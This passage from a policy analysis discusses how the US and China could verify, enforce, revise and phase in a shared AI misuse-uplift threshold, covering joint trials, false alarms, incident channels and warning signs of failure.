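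The two institutes could then exchange their evaluation results, including how many volunteers took part, which tools they had and which version of the model they used. If each institute had 100 people in each group, and 20% of them succeeded without the model, both uplift figures would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so chance alone could explain the difference between them. Combining the trials would give an uplift of 16 points with a margin of about nine, but that result would still be too uncertain to show that anyone cheated. If the agreement required developers to rule danger out, however, this developer would not have done so and should hold back its next model until a larger trial was finished.

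If Beijing refused to answer, or the results could not be explained, Washington might accuse it publicly. If the model was one that anyone can download, Washington could publish its test method and invite a third country to repeat the test. If the model was secret, Washington might have only an intelligence report that it could not show. It should then say how confident it is, and perhaps say nothing in public, because American charges about nuclear tests in the 1980s did so much harm and were probably false.

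The last step is suspension, in which Washington could stop sharing test methods or pause joint trials, and say what would make it resume. Suspending the threshold itself would be foolish. If American companies dropped their safeguards because a Chinese company had, terrorists would have two unguarded models to choose from. Washington should also keep the incident channel open throughout, though past quarrels give little reassurance that it would work. Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an aircraft collision near Hainan in 2001. Another line, between the two defence ministries, requires 48 hours' notice for a call.

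### False alarms and silence

A false alarm about weapons can be dangerous. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of the AI talks, cites a CNN report that an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in spring 2026. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. American and Chinese experts in an unofficial dialogue have warned that after some AI incidents, each government could have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

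Most false alarms about a threshold would do much less harm. If developers release 20 safe models a year and the test wrongly flags one in 20, there will be about one false alarm a year. The developer would lose some weeks of sales, and biologists would lose a useful tool. Frequent false alarms would still do harm, because officials would learn to ignore the notices.

Keeping a crossing secret can do more harm than disclosing it. If a developer finds a crossing and its government tells nobody, the other country may release an equally capable open-weight model without knowing what it can do, and the secrecy will damage trust if it is discovered later. It therefore makes sense to give private notice on fairly weak evidence, but to require much stronger evidence before accusing anyone in public.

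The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, stresses regular contact. As the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, *Before the first AI crisis*, by IST staff members Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), called for "a habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing. Officials who exchange routine messages every month are more likely to recognise an ordinary warning. IST has also adapted a method from intelligence work for spotting early signs that people are losing control of an AI system. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren presented the method in China in April (*Ahead of Beijing*, 2026). The two governments could similarly agree on the signs of serious misuse before either has to report a case.

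### Ways to revise the threshold

Any threshold will need revision as models, tests and defences change. Negotiators have three main options:

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed review dates | Neither side has to ask for a review, so holding one doesn't look like an accusation | A dangerous model may appear just after a review |
| Expert panel | It can respond to a new model within weeks | Governments may reject changes they did not negotiate |
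| Automatic expiry | An outdated rule cannot survive through neglect | The limit may lapse during an unrelated quarrel |

Even an annual review would be too slow when open-weight models catch up in a few months. Governments could let a panel update the exercises and the list of tools on its own between reviews, while keeping decisions about the level of uplift and the duty for themselves.

Automatic expiry is the riskiest option between rivals. Yang (2026) notes in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that Trump and Xi Jinping extended their trade truce by only two months in September 2026. A threshold that expired on a similar schedule would soon become something to trade for lower tariffs. Elmgren and Koh want their incident channel to include provisions for renewal, which makes sense for a channel that imposes no limits. For a threshold, it would be safer if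 only the test expired and the duty attached to it stayed in force. If the test expired without a replacement, developers would have to treat every new frontier model as over the threshold until the two sides agreed on a new one, which would give companies a strong reason to press their governments for an agreement.

A sensible combination would be a review every six months, a panel that can act between reviews, and a test that expires after two years. Either government should be free to tighten the rule for its own developers, but both should have to agree to loosen the shared rule.

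### Adding verification in stages

Governments can add checks as they learn which ones work. They could begin with joint trials of an open-weight model. Once the two countries' results had agreed to within, say, five points in two consecutive trials, each country's institute could start testing the other's public closed models and publishing its verdicts. The next stage would be declarations of large training runs, checked against computing records. Much later, foreign testers might run harmless exercises on an unreleased model at the developer's site, without being able to copy it.

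Each stage should have a published condition for starting the next, and a failure at one stage should not cancel the earlier ones. If a dispute over computing records stopped the third stage, the joint trials could continue. Godek and Elmgren also favour a phased start for their dialogue. They think the most successful US-China exchanges have met regularly, kept to a narrow subject and given both sides something useful.

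Some signs of failure would appear long before anyone could prove a breach. The clearest might be that neither government reports a crossing for a year while models keep improving, which would probably mean that developers are testing badly or keeping quiet. Results that cluster just below the limit would suggest that companies are adjusting their tests. Other bad signs would be verdicts that regularly come out after the models do, or governments that postpone reviews and leave routine messages unanswered. Two or three of these signs together should prompt an early review, even if both governments still say they support the agreement.
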